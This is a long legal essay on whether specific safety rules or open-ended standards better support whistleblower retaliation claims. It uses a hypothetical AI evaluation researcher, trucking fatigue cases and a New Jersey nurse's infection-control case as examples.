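# Specific Safety Rules and Open-Ended Standards as Grounds for Protected Whistleblowing in AI

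## How a report becomes legally protected, and how rules differ from standards

A whistleblower law forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. A report covered by such a law is a protected disclosure, and an employee whose employer punished her for one can bring a retaliation claim, usually for compensation or for her old job back. The United States has no single whistleblower statute for private companies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the existing law as a "patchwork". It includes federal statutes for particular industries such as railways and food, state statutes that differ in breadth, and doctrines made by judges, whose reach is hard to predict even with a lawyer's help. Many of these laws protect a report only if it concerns a breach of law. Protection then depends on a second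 law, the one the employer may have breached, and on how its drafters wrote it. They may have written a specific rule, such as a deadline or a numerical limit, which fixes the law's content in advance. Or they may have written an open-ended standard, such as "reasonable care", and left courts to settle its content case by case.

Suppose a researcher works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her team tests models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. She thinks the latest test was too weak. The testers gave the model only ten attempts at each task and withheld the search and coding tools that customers will have, so its low score is weak evidence of what a determined misuser could do with it. She writes this to her manager. The company releases the model anyway and dismisses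 her a month later. What does she have to show to win a retaliation claim?

### The parts of a retaliation claim

She probably works in California, as most people who build frontier models do. LawAI considers California Labor Code section 1102.5 their most important whistleblower law. Under the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, an employee may take information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

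So she first needs a protected disclosure. Her email went to the right person, since her manager has authority over her; journalists are not on the list of recipients. The section applies whether or not reporting is part of an employee's duties, so it doesn't matter that finding weak tests is her job. She told her manager that a test was weak, and most of the difficulty in her claim is identifying a statute or regulation that a company violates by running a weak test.

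The company must have known about the report, or it cannot have punished her for it. An email to her manager would show that it knew, but an anonymous tip to a regulator might not. California goes a little further. According to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Whistleblower Protections*, the state's ban also covers an employer that acts because it believes an employee may disclose something, even if she never does. The company must also have taken an adverse action, meaning one that really worsened her position at work, and dismissal clearly counts.

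Next she has to link the dismissal to the email. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to California employment law, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in January 2022 that courts must weigh the proof under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, not the framework the US Supreme Court set out in 1973. Under section 1102.6, the employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer can then avoid liability only by proving with clear and convincing evidence, a much heavier burden, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons independent of the report.

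Employers sometimes win by showing that they had other reasons for acting against an employee. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), decided by the California Court of Appeal, Cynthia Vatalaro had complained that she was working below her job classification. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the recommendation to end her probation cited specific emails, remarks and conduct in meetings as insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest. The county returned her to her old classification. She sued, lost without a trial, and lost again on appeal. The same could happen to an AI researcher, because people who think a safety test is inadequate tend to argue about it for weeks before anyone fires them. The emails that prove the disclosure are also the ones an employer will produce as evidence that the researcher was difficult to work with.

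If her claim succeeds, the employer may have to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. Seyfarth's guide also lists a civil penalty of $10,000 and, since 2020, attorney's fees.

### Reasonable belief

"Reasonable cause to believe" is California's wording for the reasonable belief test, which appears in varying forms across whistleblower law. The test has a subjective half and an objective half. The employee must actually have believed that there was a breach, and a reasonable person in the same position could have believed it too. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*, the county disputed both halves, arguing, according to Justia's summary, that Vatalaro could not show a reasonable belief, "or any belief at all", in a violation of any law. The researcher could easily fail the subjective half. If her email reads "I know nothing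 legally requires more than ten attempts, but this is dangerous", it would be the company's best evidence that she did not believe there was a breach.

She does not have to prove that the company broke the law. The recent California authority is *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, from December 2025, in which the employee was wrong about what the law forbids. Manuel Contreras found that coworkers with similar duties earned more than he did and concluded that the company was violating the state's Equal Pay Act. The Act forbids pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras testified that he did not think any of those explained his pay. JD Supra's *Wage Complaints in California* recounts that the company sent him home and dismissed him the next day. A jury awarded him more than $182,000. The trial judge threw out the whistleblower part of the verdict because Contreras had complained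 of something the Act does not forbid, but the Court of Appeal restored it.

Contreras's mistake was plain, but his circumstances made it reasonable. He had a tenth-grade education and had read an FAQ about the Act that a person without legal training could easily misread, the National Law Review notes. According to Fair Measures, a deputy labor commissioner had also told him that there was a potential violation. The employer warned that protecting him would allow claims based on any mistaken belief, however outlandish. The court answered that the belief must still be objectively reasonable, CalChamber's *Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee’s Retaliation Claim* reports. That requirement favors a layperson over an AI researcher, since courts tend to hold specialists to what a specialist would know.

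The court set a firmer limit when it agreed with the employer that nobody can rely on the violation of a law that does not exist. Contreras had misread a real statute, and he won because he could point to "some legal foundation for his suspicion", a phrase that Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* quotes from the opinion. That foundation is the legal basis of the report, meaning the law, rule or duty that the whistleblower alleges the employer breached.

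There may be no statute that the researcher could even mistakenly believe was violated. LawAI gave an example close to hers before California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53. In the example, internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards). The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release violated some law or regulation. Yet the employee has far stronger evidence than the researcher with the ten attempts, who can only say that nobody looked hard enough.

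Test results are often trade secrets, and disclosing them wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but, as LawAI points out, only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". A researcher who takes the test logs to a regulator without a suspected violation therefore has neither job protection nor this immunity.

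### When the law gets its content

Whether she has a legal basis depends on what safety law applies to her employer, and that law can take the form of rules or standards. Lawyers have long argued about rules and standards and have often meant different things by the words. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor who works on the economics of law, distinguished them only by timing in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). The lawmaker supplies the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or other adjudicator supplies the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody has done. His encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), gives an example from water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and lets an adjudicator decide,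 after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

Either way, somebody has to find out which substances are dangerous, and the form of the law determines who pays for it. With the list, the regulator pays for the studies once, before any release, whereas with the bare prohibition each factory that is unsure what it may discharge has to pay to find out, and the parties and the court pay again in each dispute. So rules cost more to make than standards but less to use. Kaplow concludes that rules do best where the same activity occurs often, as with the fluids of dry cleaners and garages, because many small businesses would otherwise each have to study the same chemicals, and most of them couldn't. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the regulator's study may cost more than it saves. People are also more likely to do what the law requires, and less likely to give up something harmless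 out of fear, when they can learn cheaply what it requires.

Kaplow's analysis covers the people who must obey the law and the adjudicators who apply it, but it should also include an employee deciding whether to report. She too has to work out what the law requires, before any court has ruled and with far less money than her employer. Under a rule she can consult a list, whereas under a standard she has to predict how a court would judge the conduct.

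Kaplow's reasoning supports a standard for frontier AI less strongly than it first seems to. His case for using standards to govern rare activities appears to fit, because only a handful of companies do the work. Their methods also change within months, so a test protocol fixed by a regulator today might be obsolete by the next release. But a standard leaves the researcher guessing, and Kaplow observes that lawmakers can revise rules when they learn more. He notes that heavily rule-governed fields such as tax and environmental regulation do not change more slowly than the law of negligence. He also warns against counting court cases to measure how often an activity occurs. Frontier AI testing may be a frequent activity even with few developers, since they may run thousands of tests.

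Rules and standards also differ by degree. If everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study on which substances are dangerous, then a bare ban on "hazardous substances" works almost like a list. A published AI testing guide that judges were known to rely on would have the same effect. The wording of a "reasonable care" duty would still be vague, but a researcher could point to a specific passage in the guide. Similarly, once a court has held that ten attempts without tools fell short of reasonable care, the next researcher has something close to a rule. Kaplow is rather skeptical of making rules through precedent, because people who act before the ruling get no guidance from it, and the court often knows little more by then than a regulator could have found out at the start. The earliest whistleblowers therefore carry the most legal risk.

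### Transparency, accessibility and congruence

Timing does not tell a drafter which words to choose. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), approached the problem from that side. Colin Diver, then a law professor at Boston University, started from three qualities that a drafter would want. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined and universally accepted meanings among the people it addresses. It is accessible if they can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive difficulty or effort. And it is congruent if it produces the conduct that the policymaker was after. (Diver uses "rule" for any wording of a policy, so what Kaplow calls a standard is a rule here too.)

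His example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the risk they pose costs society more than replacing them would. One version of the rule bars anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after turning sixty. Another bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables that disqualify pilots for certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is perfectly transparent, but it is over-inclusive, because it grounds many pilots who should keep flying, and it may also be under-inclusive, because it may leave some flying who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" version appears to match the policymaker's aim, but different people will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

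Diver tries to solve this problem with better drafting and fails. If the age limit exempts especially fit people, someone must define fitness, either vaguely ("reasonably healthy") or absurdly (he suggests a 150-pound press and a five-mile run in 40 minutes). Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" helps little, because nobody knows what the factors mean or how much weight to give each one. A more transparent rule, he writes, may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication", so that the drafter, rather than the people applying the rule, draws the line in the wrong place.

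Diver was writing about agencies and the industries they regulate, but his example also applies to whistleblowing if a co-pilot reports the captain. Under the birthday rule, a co-pilot who reports that the captain turned sixty in March has an indisputable legal basis, even if the captain is in excellent health, because the date of birth proves the violation. If the captain is 52 but can no longer read the instruments at night, the co-pilot has no legal basis for a report, because no rule forbids the captain to fly. The "unreasonable risk" standard provides a legal basis for the eyesight report, but the airline can dispute the risk and will use a doctor's opinion to do so. For someone who reports from inside an organisation, accessibility also includes access to the facts. The tables might cover the captain's eyesight precisely, but the co-pilot can't look up the right row without the captain's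 medical file.

Diver's considerations favour different kinds of rules for AI testing. He expects highly transparent rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and a weak internal test is very easy to conceal. But he expects flexible or intricate formulas where wrong classifications have serious consequences, as wrongly clearing a model for release could. He also predicts that bodies with many members who disagree, especially legislatures, will choose vague wording because it requires the least agreement. This prediction concerns politics, not what would protect people, but it may explain a good deal about the laws that AI researchers get.

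### What the wording does to a report

The researcher's employer could be subject to two laws. One is a specific rule that requires a developer, in any test for biological-weapons capability, to give the model the tools that customers will have and at least fifty attempts at each task. The other is an open-ended standard that requires a developer to take reasonable care to assess severe risks before release.

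Her email is very well protected under the rule, because the log shows ten attempts, the law requires fifty, and the company can dispute only the log. She would have the same protection if the log showed forty-nine, even though one missing attempt would put nobody in more danger. But if the company runs all fifty attempts with badly written tasks, or never tests for cyberattacks, she has no legal basis for protection, however alarming the gap in testing. *Contreras* would not help her, because she knows the rule doesn't cover these problems.

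Every one of these complaints has a legal basis under the standard. Whether her belief in a breach is reasonable is harder to say. Diver suggests measuring transparency by giving many people the same facts and seeing how far their answers agree. If a hundred experienced evaluators looked at the ten-attempt test, nearly all of them would find a breach of the fifty-attempt rule, but perhaps only forty would find a breach of "reasonable care". Her belief could still qualify, because the test, taken literally, is whether a reasonable person *could* have believed in a breach, and forty reasonable people did. On this reading vagueness helps her, because when a law has many sensible interpretations, more mistaken beliefs about it count as reasonable.

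That point deserves more weight than it usually gets, but relying on it would be unwise. A court can look at the sixty and conclude that she had a professional disagreement about test methods rather than a suspicion that the company was breaking the law. She may need experts of her own to show that the forty exist. Some whistleblower statutes also demand more than a belief that a reasonable person could hold, and under those an even split would defeat her claim. Above all, she has to decide whether to send the email before she knows any of this. LawAI expects more potential whistleblowers to come forward when they face less uncertainty, and a standard with no case law behind it adds to their uncertainty.

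A report about a real hazard is protected only if the hazard has a legal basis and the whistleblower's belief in a breach counts as reasonable. A specific rule covers few hazards, but a belief that someone breached it is easy to defend as reasonable. An open-ended standard covers nearly every hazard but leaves the belief open to dispute. One can compare legal designs by estimating the share of hazards each covers and the chance that the belief would count as reasonable, then multiplying the two. How much a dispute over the belief weakens the whistleblower's protection depends on the statute and the evidence she can bring, not only on the wording of the rule or standard.

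The other route is danger-based protection, which covers reports of a serious danger even when no law was broken. Illinois protects any employee who reports an employer's activity in the good-faith belief that it "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety."

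## Tired truck drivers under an hours limit and a fatigue standard

Federal law gives truck drivers in the United States danger-based protection, and two regulations address fatigue in particular. One is a specific rule that caps the hours a driver may spend at the wheel. The other is an open-ended standard that forbids anyone to drive when too tired to do it safely. Trucking therefore shows how each kind of provision serves an employee when the hazard is the same. The Labor Department has decided drivers' retaliation claims since 1984, so there is a long record of who won and on what evidence.

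### The hours limit and the fatigue provision

Section 395.3 of the federal motor carrier safety regulations limits the hours of truck drivers who carry goods. A driver must first take ten consecutive hours off duty. According to the February 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *§ 395.3*, she must stop driving fourteen hours after coming on duty, even if she spent half the day waiting at a loading dock. She may drive for eleven of those hours, according to the Washington State Patrol's *CFR 395 HOS Overview* (2021). She also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight days if her company runs trucks every day of the week. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller's *§395.3 Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles* (2026) still listed all these limits in July 2026.

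The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, loosened the limits a little in *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020). Drivers now need their 30-minute break only after eight hours of actual driving, and they get up to two more hours when they run into adverse conditions. So a company can sometimes argue that a driver had more time than she thought, but the argument is about a few definite facts, most of which are in her log. Most drivers must keep that log on an electronic device, which nobody may tamper with.

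Section 392.3, the fatigue provision, forbids a driver to operate a truck, and a company to require or permit it, while the driver's ability or alertness is "so impaired, or so likely to become impaired" by fatigue, illness or any other cause that driving would be unsafe. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) makes one exception. In a grave emergency where stopping would increase the hazard, the driver may continue to the nearest safe place. The section is a standard, much like Diver's "unreasonable risk" wording for airline pilots, although trucking lawyers call it "the fatigue rule". It sets no numerical limit, and two people looking at the same yawning driver can disagree about whether he is breaking it.

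### Complaints and refusals

Congress passed the whistleblower statute for trucking, now 49 U.S.C. 31105, in 1983. A driver who thinks her employer punished her for a safety report has 180 days to file a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, then to a federal appeals court. Trucking companies need to keep hours records for only six months, according to TruckCodex's *Hours of Service Rules (Property-Carrying Drivers)*, so a driver who waits until the last week to file may soon lose her best evidence.

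The statute's complaint clause protects an employee who "has filed a complaint" related to a violation of a truck safety regulation. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company was violating one, according to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA) Whistleblower Protection* (2019). An oral complaint to a supervisor counts. The Secretary of Labor held in 1987 that the driver does not have to name the regulation, according to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest*. The statute also protects a driver whom the company wrongly suspects of being about to complain.

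Two further clauses protect a driver who refuses to drive. Under the violation clause, she may refuse because "the operation violates a regulation, standard, or order" on truck safety. Under the apprehension clause, she may refuse because she reasonably fears that the vehicle's hazardous condition will seriously injure her or the public. Her fear is reasonable only if a reasonable person in her position would conclude that there was a real danger, and she must first have asked the employer to correct the problem without success. This danger-based protection doesn't require a breach of any regulation, but the violation clause does. For a tired driver, it matters a great deal whether that breach must be real or only reasonably believed.

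The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit answered that question in Judge Friedman's opinion in *Koch Foods, Inc. v. Secretary, U.S. Dept. of Labor* (2013). Timothy Bailey hauled live chickens to a processing plant. After Koch Foods bought the plant, it brought in longer trailers that held more cages, and some arrived over the legal limit of 80,000 pounds. Bailey drove one that weighed about 84,000. The next day he refused to take another trailer of the same type because he judged that it was also overweight. Another driver took it, and Bailey waited half an hour for a different load. The company suspended and then fired him.

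The administrative law judge found Bailey's belief reasonable and never decided what the trailer weighed. Bailey's supervisor testified that he had seen the weight ticket and that the trailer was within the limit, but the ticket itself was not in evidence. The Review Board upheld Bailey's award. It had long required a real violation in refusal cases, but now it held that a refusal qualifies if driving would break the law on the facts as the driver reasonably believed them to be. (On its wording, even this test would forgive only mistakes about facts, such as the weight of a trailer. Contreras had misunderstood the law.)

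The court threw out the award and sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the trailer was actually overweight. Friedman reasoned that Congress had written a reasonableness test into the apprehension clause but not into the violation clause next to it. The 1983 text had protected refusals "when such operation constitutes a violation", which even the Labor Department agreed meant an actual violation, and Congress said its 1994 rewording made no substantive change. He also thought it plausible that Congress would protect complaints more broadly than refusals, because a refusal can hold up a company's work.

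The textual argument is hard to answer. The practical argument looks weaker on Bailey's facts, since his refusal delayed the company by about half an hour, and his alternative was to haul a load he reasonably thought illegal and complain afterwards. But OSHA has adopted the court's reading, and it instructs investigators in its guide that a reasonable belief is not enough under the violation clause. Bailey's case also shows that a worker may be unable to prove a violation even when the rule is specific. He relied on a fixed weight limit, but the only document that could have settled his claim was a ticket that his supervisor had seen and the judge had not.

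### What drivers have had to prove

A driver who relies on the hours limits usually has better access to the facts than Bailey had. In *Anderson v. Timex Logistics*, which the Board decided in 2014, the company sent a driver alone from Seattle to San Francisco with what the broker called a "hot shipment", to be driven straight through. The trip was more than 800 miles and required about 16 hours of driving. After 9.75 hours he stopped to rest. The broker sent another company to pick up the load from his truck and charged his employer $1,500. The employer soon fired him, giving the missed delivery as one of its reasons. According to the Department of Labor's digest, he won under the violation clause. He had not reached the eleven-hour limit when he stopped, but he didn't need to, because anyone could see from the length of the trip that the assignment was illegal from the start.

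Drivers lose hours cases when they cannot show that their hours would have exceeded the limit. In *Hilburn v. James Boone Trucking* (2005), a driver said that a run would have taken him over 70 hours in eight days. The logs did not support his claim, he was testifying from memory a year and nine months later, and different combinations of the evidence gave different totals. The Board ruled against him, and his honest belief that the run would break the limit was irrelevant, as Bailey's would be.

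Proving a breach of the fatigue provision is much harder. In *Eash v. Roadway Express* (2005), a driver had refused two dispatches because he was too tired. He offered scientific studies on the poor quality of daytime and broken sleep, and on the effects of being woken in the middle of one's main sleep. He also testified that he needed six hours of sleep in every 24 to function adequately. The provision sets no minimum amount of sleep, so the six hours he named became the threshold. The evidence showed that he had slept for more than six hours before each dispatch, and the Board affirmed that he had not proved a violation.

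Numbers can also help a driver prove fatigue. In *Hornbuckle v. Yellow Freight System* (1992), a driver pulled over to sleep after 19.5 hours awake, which he had spent partly driving and partly waiting for the company to send him out. The company put a letter in his file for delaying freight. The Secretary of Labor, who decided these appeals before the Board existed, found that the stop was protected activity. The 19.5 hours awake were enough to show that he was tired, without any measurement of his sleepiness. Most drivers who refuse a dispatch have less extreme figures, so a judge has to decide how tired the driver felt on a night months or years earlier.

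The apprehension clause is easier for a driver to satisfy. In *Melton v. Yellow Transportation* (2008), a driver expected to leave at six in the morning, but the company put him on hold without a new departure time. He was entitled to only two hours' notice before a nine-hour drive. The Board found that the clause protected him because he reasonably feared a serious accident, and it did not require him to prove that he would have been unfit to drive. In an earlier case over badly loaded containers, an administrative law judge could not tell what the containers had weighed, so the drivers could not prove a breach of the weight limit. They succeeded under the apprehension clause because much the same evidence established a real danger.

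It is unclear how far a tired driver can rely on the apprehension clause, though, because its words refer to the *vehicle's* hazardous condition. The Board has read them to include the driver's condition, reasoning that Congress did not want employers to force drivers into unsafe acts. A court that reads the clause as literally as Friedman read the violation clause might disagree. OSHA's guide lists illness and fatigue under the violation clause, and its example for the apprehension clause is a truck with a defective steering bolt. FMCSA's guidance on the fatigue provision, *§392.3 Ill or fatigued operator* (2020), mentions only the violation clause.

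### An alert driver past the limit and an exhausted driver within it

Suppose Marta has driven for eleven hours since six in the morning, with an hour of stops. She slept well and feels fine. Her dispatcher wants her to drive another forty minutes to the warehouse. She refuses, and the company fires her.

The hours limit covers Marta completely, and she can prove it with her electronic log and the dispatcher's message. The fatigue provision does not apply, because she is not tired and could not honestly claim to fear an accident, but this does not weaken her case. The Board decided a similar case in *Roberts v. Marshall Durbin Co.* (2004), where a driver refused to take a truck with defective windshield wipers nine miles to a repair shop on a sunny day. His supervisor appealed to common sense. According to the Department of Labor's digest, the Board replied that the regulation gave drivers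 no discretion to ignore the defect, and it held that the violation clause protected the refusal even though the wipers posed no danger. The company's best defense against Marta is an exception, such as the extra time for adverse conditions. If she had misread the display and had two hours left, she would lose.

Joe took his ten hours off duty, but his daughter was ill and he slept for only three of them. Five hours into his drive, he drifts onto the rumble strip twice. He parks, tells the dispatcher that he can't go on, and loses his job too. Marta could rely on her log, but the company can use Joe's against him because it shows that he had six hours of legal driving left. The hours limit therefore gives him no legal basis for stopping, but the fatigue provision does, because it forbids him to drive in this state however many legal hours he has left.

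Joe needs evidence of his condition that night. A dashboard camera may have recorded the drifting, and a text message describing it to the dispatcher would be better evidence than his account a year later. His wife can testify about his sleep. In a 2000 case about illness, the judge believed a driver and his fiancée over a supervisor who thought the driver was faking, and the Board accepted this. Joe does not need an expert, and hiring one may not help. In *Stauffer v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2001), the Board was unimpressed by a sleep specialist who had not met the driver before the hearing. It also held against the driver that he drove five miles to another store to sleep after refusing to move trailers because he was too tired, so Joe should stay where he parked.

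A driver also has to tell his employer specifically why he stopped. One driver had worked more than 80 hours in the previous seven days, and the Secretary of Labor agreed in 1994 that anyone would reasonably feel tired after that. His claim failed because the evidence did not show that he had told his employer about it. Having mentioned fatigue to the employer can help even a driver whom the judge does not believe. Roderick Carter said that his delays were fatigue breaks, but the judge and the Board rejected his explanation. Business Insurance's *Court orders Labor Department to reconsider fired truck driver’s retaliation* reports that a federal appeals court sent the case back, noting among other things that the company agreed he had mentioned the breaks to a supervisor about a month before it fired him.

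Joe's compliance with the hours limit will count against him as well. In *Brandt v. United Parcel Service* (1995), an administrative law judge treated driving within the hours limits as presumptively safe. A driver can rebut that presumption by showing something unusual about his own situation, as Joe can with the sick child. The Board later held that a company's compliance with the limits does not automatically defeat a fatigue claim. But when another driver argued that an on-call system left people chronically exhausted while obeying every hours limit, the Board refused to consider the objection. It said he was really asking for different limits and should take that up with the Department of Transportation. The standard can therefore protect a driver who was dangerously tired on one night much better than one who refuses work because a lawful schedule wears everybody out.

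### What a complaint adds

Joe also complained when he rang the dispatcher. If he said that sending him on would break the fatigue provision, the complaint clause protects that statement as long as he reasonably believed it, and he does not have to prove how impaired he was. The Secretary of Labor held in 1995 that complaints to managers about long hours and the resulting fatigue were enough to start a claim. OSHA tells its investigators that when a refusal is unprotected, they should look for complaints the driver made before the refusal or between the refusal and the punishment.

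This may not save his job. The company will say that it fired him for leaving a load at the roadside and would have done so even if he had never mentioned fatigue. If it proves that with clear and convincing evidence, his complaint will not protect him. He would be in a stronger position had he complained and kept driving, because the company would then have only the complaint to punish. The law on complaints and refusals therefore gives the surest protection to an exhausted driver who complains but keeps driving, which the fatigue provision forbids. Nor can he claim protection for a refusal by driving "under protest", because the Board and a federal appeals court have both held that a driver who drives has not refused.

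A complaint based on a vague regulation can still fail the reasonable belief test. In *Calhoun v. United Parcel Service* (2009), a driver wanted to inspect his truck by hand, beyond what the company's procedure required. He relied on regulations that essentially say nobody should drive a truck without being satisfied that it is safe. His inspections took more than twice as long as those of other drivers on the route. The court held that he could not reasonably believe the company was violating the regulations, because its procedure was reasonable and he had not shown that his extra checks were needed. Otherwise, it said, companies and regulators would have to judge a separate inspection routine for every driver. Joe has a stronger case than Calhoun because he can point to the rumble strip. Calhoun had only a stricter idea of what being careful required, and the AI researcher is in roughly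 the same position when she says that ten attempts were too few.

Her email is a complaint, so under a statute like this one she would need only a reasonable belief. If she instead refused to sign the release approval, under a clause like the violation clause, she would have to prove that the company had actually failed to take reasonable care. This stricter test does little harm when the breach is as easy to prove as Marta's eleventh hour, as a missing test attempt under a fifty-attempt rule would be, but under a standard it can take away most of the protection. The fatigue provision can protect Joe where the hours limit does not, but he can rely on it with some confidence only where the law requires a reasonable belief about his tiredness, rather than proof afterwards.

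## A nurse's infection warning and the need for a measurable standard

Joe would have an easier case under the wording of New Jersey's whistleblower law, the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA) of 1986. CEPA applies the reasonable belief test to refusals as well as complaints, so an employee who refuses to take part in a practice doesn't have to prove a breach. An employee may also object to a practice that breaks no law if she reasonably believes it is incompatible with "a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. Since 1997, licensed and certified health professionals have also been able to report "improper quality of patient care", which the Act defines as a breach of a law, a regulation or "any professional code of ethics".

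James Hitesman, a New Jersey nurse who thought a nursing home was mishandling an infection, lost his whistleblower case, even though in principle few whistleblowers are better placed.

### January 2008 at Bridgeway

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014) describes a nursing home, run by Bridgeway, with about 145 patients, most of them elderly. Hitesman supervised the evening shift and kept a log of admissions, staff absences and similar events. In January 2008 he recorded that five staff members had missed work with respiratory and stomach symptoms, and that many patients had similar symptoms. He later testified that he had learned of fifty cases. The director of nursing, Frances Gerber, testified that the staff had noticed nothing in common among the illnesses.

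Hitesman emailed management around midnight on January 11. Gerber answered that illness could spread by contact and that hand-washing was important. Hitesman asked how the medical director knew that it was spreading by contact and whether anyone had run tests. Over the next few days, he contacted three public bodies under the name Bill Yates. The township board of health told him it oversaw only the home's kitchen sanitation. The county health department asked Gerber for information, and she supplied it. The state health department told him it would not get involved unless the county asked, but one of its investigators called the home the next day to ask about an "epidemic". The administrator said there wasn't one. When managers asked Hitesman about the calls, he denied making them.

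He then heard that a patient with stomach symptoms had gone into hospital over the weekend and died of septicemia, a blood infection. On January 22 he gave a television station copies of his logs, in which he had blacked out some details but left some room numbers legible. The next morning a reporter approached Bridgeway's chief executive in the parking lot and asked whether he knew that "people are dying in your building." Hitesman admitted that afternoon to contacting the station and the authorities. Two days later Bridgeway fired him, citing his contact with the media and the confidentiality of the logs.

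Hitesman argued that Bridgeway had really fired him for his calls to the authorities. He never claimed that CEPA protected the disclosure to the television station. In 2011 a jury found that his belief was objectively reasonable and that the calls had been a determinative reason for the dismissal, but it awarded him nothing, even though a stipulation before the court put his lost income at $59,000. The judge declined to ask the jurors what they had meant, and both sides appealed. The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate court, threw out the finding of liability and called the dispute a "difference of opinion". In June 2014 the Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to one, that the case should never have reached the jury, so it did not have to reconcile the jury's findings with its decision to award nothing.

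### The holding

Justice Patterson's majority opinion depends on a requirement that the judge find a "substantial nexus", or close connection, between the conduct the employee complained about and a law or other recognized authority. The jury applies the reasonable belief test only after the judge finds that connection. In California, a real statute was enough even though Contreras had misread it, but Hitesman needed an authority of the right kind.

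The authority has to govern the employer and distinguish acceptable from unacceptable conduct in the activity at issue. For claims based on public policy, the New Jersey Supreme Court asked for "a high degree of public certitude" about which conduct is acceptable, and it repeated an earlier warning against policies that are "vague, controversial, unsettled". It wanted to keep routine arguments about how to run a workplace out of court. *Employee's Objection Must Relate to Violation of Measurable Standard*, a summary by the law firm Rabner Baumgart Ben-Asher & Nirenberg, explains that the employee must believe the employer failed to do something required or did something prohibited, not just that it should have done something safer.

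This test favors specific rules but does not strictly require them. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil* (1998), the same court had found a clear policy against high concentrations of benzene in gasoline. It drew on American and Japanese regulations, a Japanese industry guideline and New Jersey's product liability laws, which together left little doubt about what an oil company should avoid. The majority's other examples of successful claims rested on state safety requirements for school metal shops and on laws against prostitution.

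### Three sources that failed

Hitesman relied mainly on section 3.5 of the American nurses' code of ethics, which requires a nurse to take "appropriate action" against incompetent, unethical or illegal practice and, if necessary, to report it to an outside authority. He conceded under cross-examination that the code applied to him but not to Bridgeway. The majority also found that the code could not be used to judge Bridgeway's conduct, because it covers how nurses should respond to deficient care but does not define it or set a standard for controlling infection in a nursing home.

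Hitesman objected that this reading removed professional codes from a statute that expressly mentions them. The objection has some force, because such codes mostly bind professionals, and few both govern a nursing home and set a standard for how it should handle stomach illness. The majority replied that a code could still count in an appropriate case, and pointed to a 1982 decision about a pharmacist who had complained that his pharmacy closed while the surrounding grocery store stayed open. The pharmacists' code bound both him and his employer, and it reinforced state pharmacy laws that he also cited.

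Bridgeway's own employee handbook described how it would operate, so the handbook came closer to governing the employer. In its code of conduct, Bridgeway promised to comply with state and federal law and to give patients the services "identified as needed". But the code did not define an adequate response to infectious disease, or to any other condition. The majority contrasted the handbook with a guide in an earlier case about a metalwork teacher, which specifically incorporated state safety regulations. A handbook can therefore support a claim by connecting the employer's conduct to law, but a general promise to obey the law is not enough.

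The statement of residents' rights had the least to do with infection. As Hitesman described it, residents could choose their doctors, take part in decisions about their care and expect protection from social isolation. That last right is hard to reconcile with his complaint, since he thought Bridgeway should have stopped residents from eating together. The trial record didn't include the statement itself, only a form in which he acknowledged having reviewed it.

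### The infection-control regulation

A New Jersey regulation covered exactly this subject. It required nursing homes to adopt and follow written infection-control policies consistent with the latest publications of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The regulation incorporated the CDC's guidance on isolating patients, which includes the "standard precautions". Under these, staff treat every patient as possibly infectious, wash their hands, and wear gloves, gowns, masks or goggles depending on the exposure they expect.

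Justice Albin, the only dissenter, thought this was enough to send the case to the jury. Hitesman had testified that the standard precautions came from the CDC and state health policies, and explained when staff should wash their hands or use masks and gloves. The trial judge had identified the regulation in a written opinion before trial, and when Bridgeway asked for dismissal, he refused to reopen the question of which law applied. Under New Jersey precedent, either the court or the employee may identify the law. Albin quoted the court's own statement that CEPA is not meant "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". He also thought the nurses' code governed Bridgeway, since a company acts through its employees, but he accepted that the code meant little here without the precautions.

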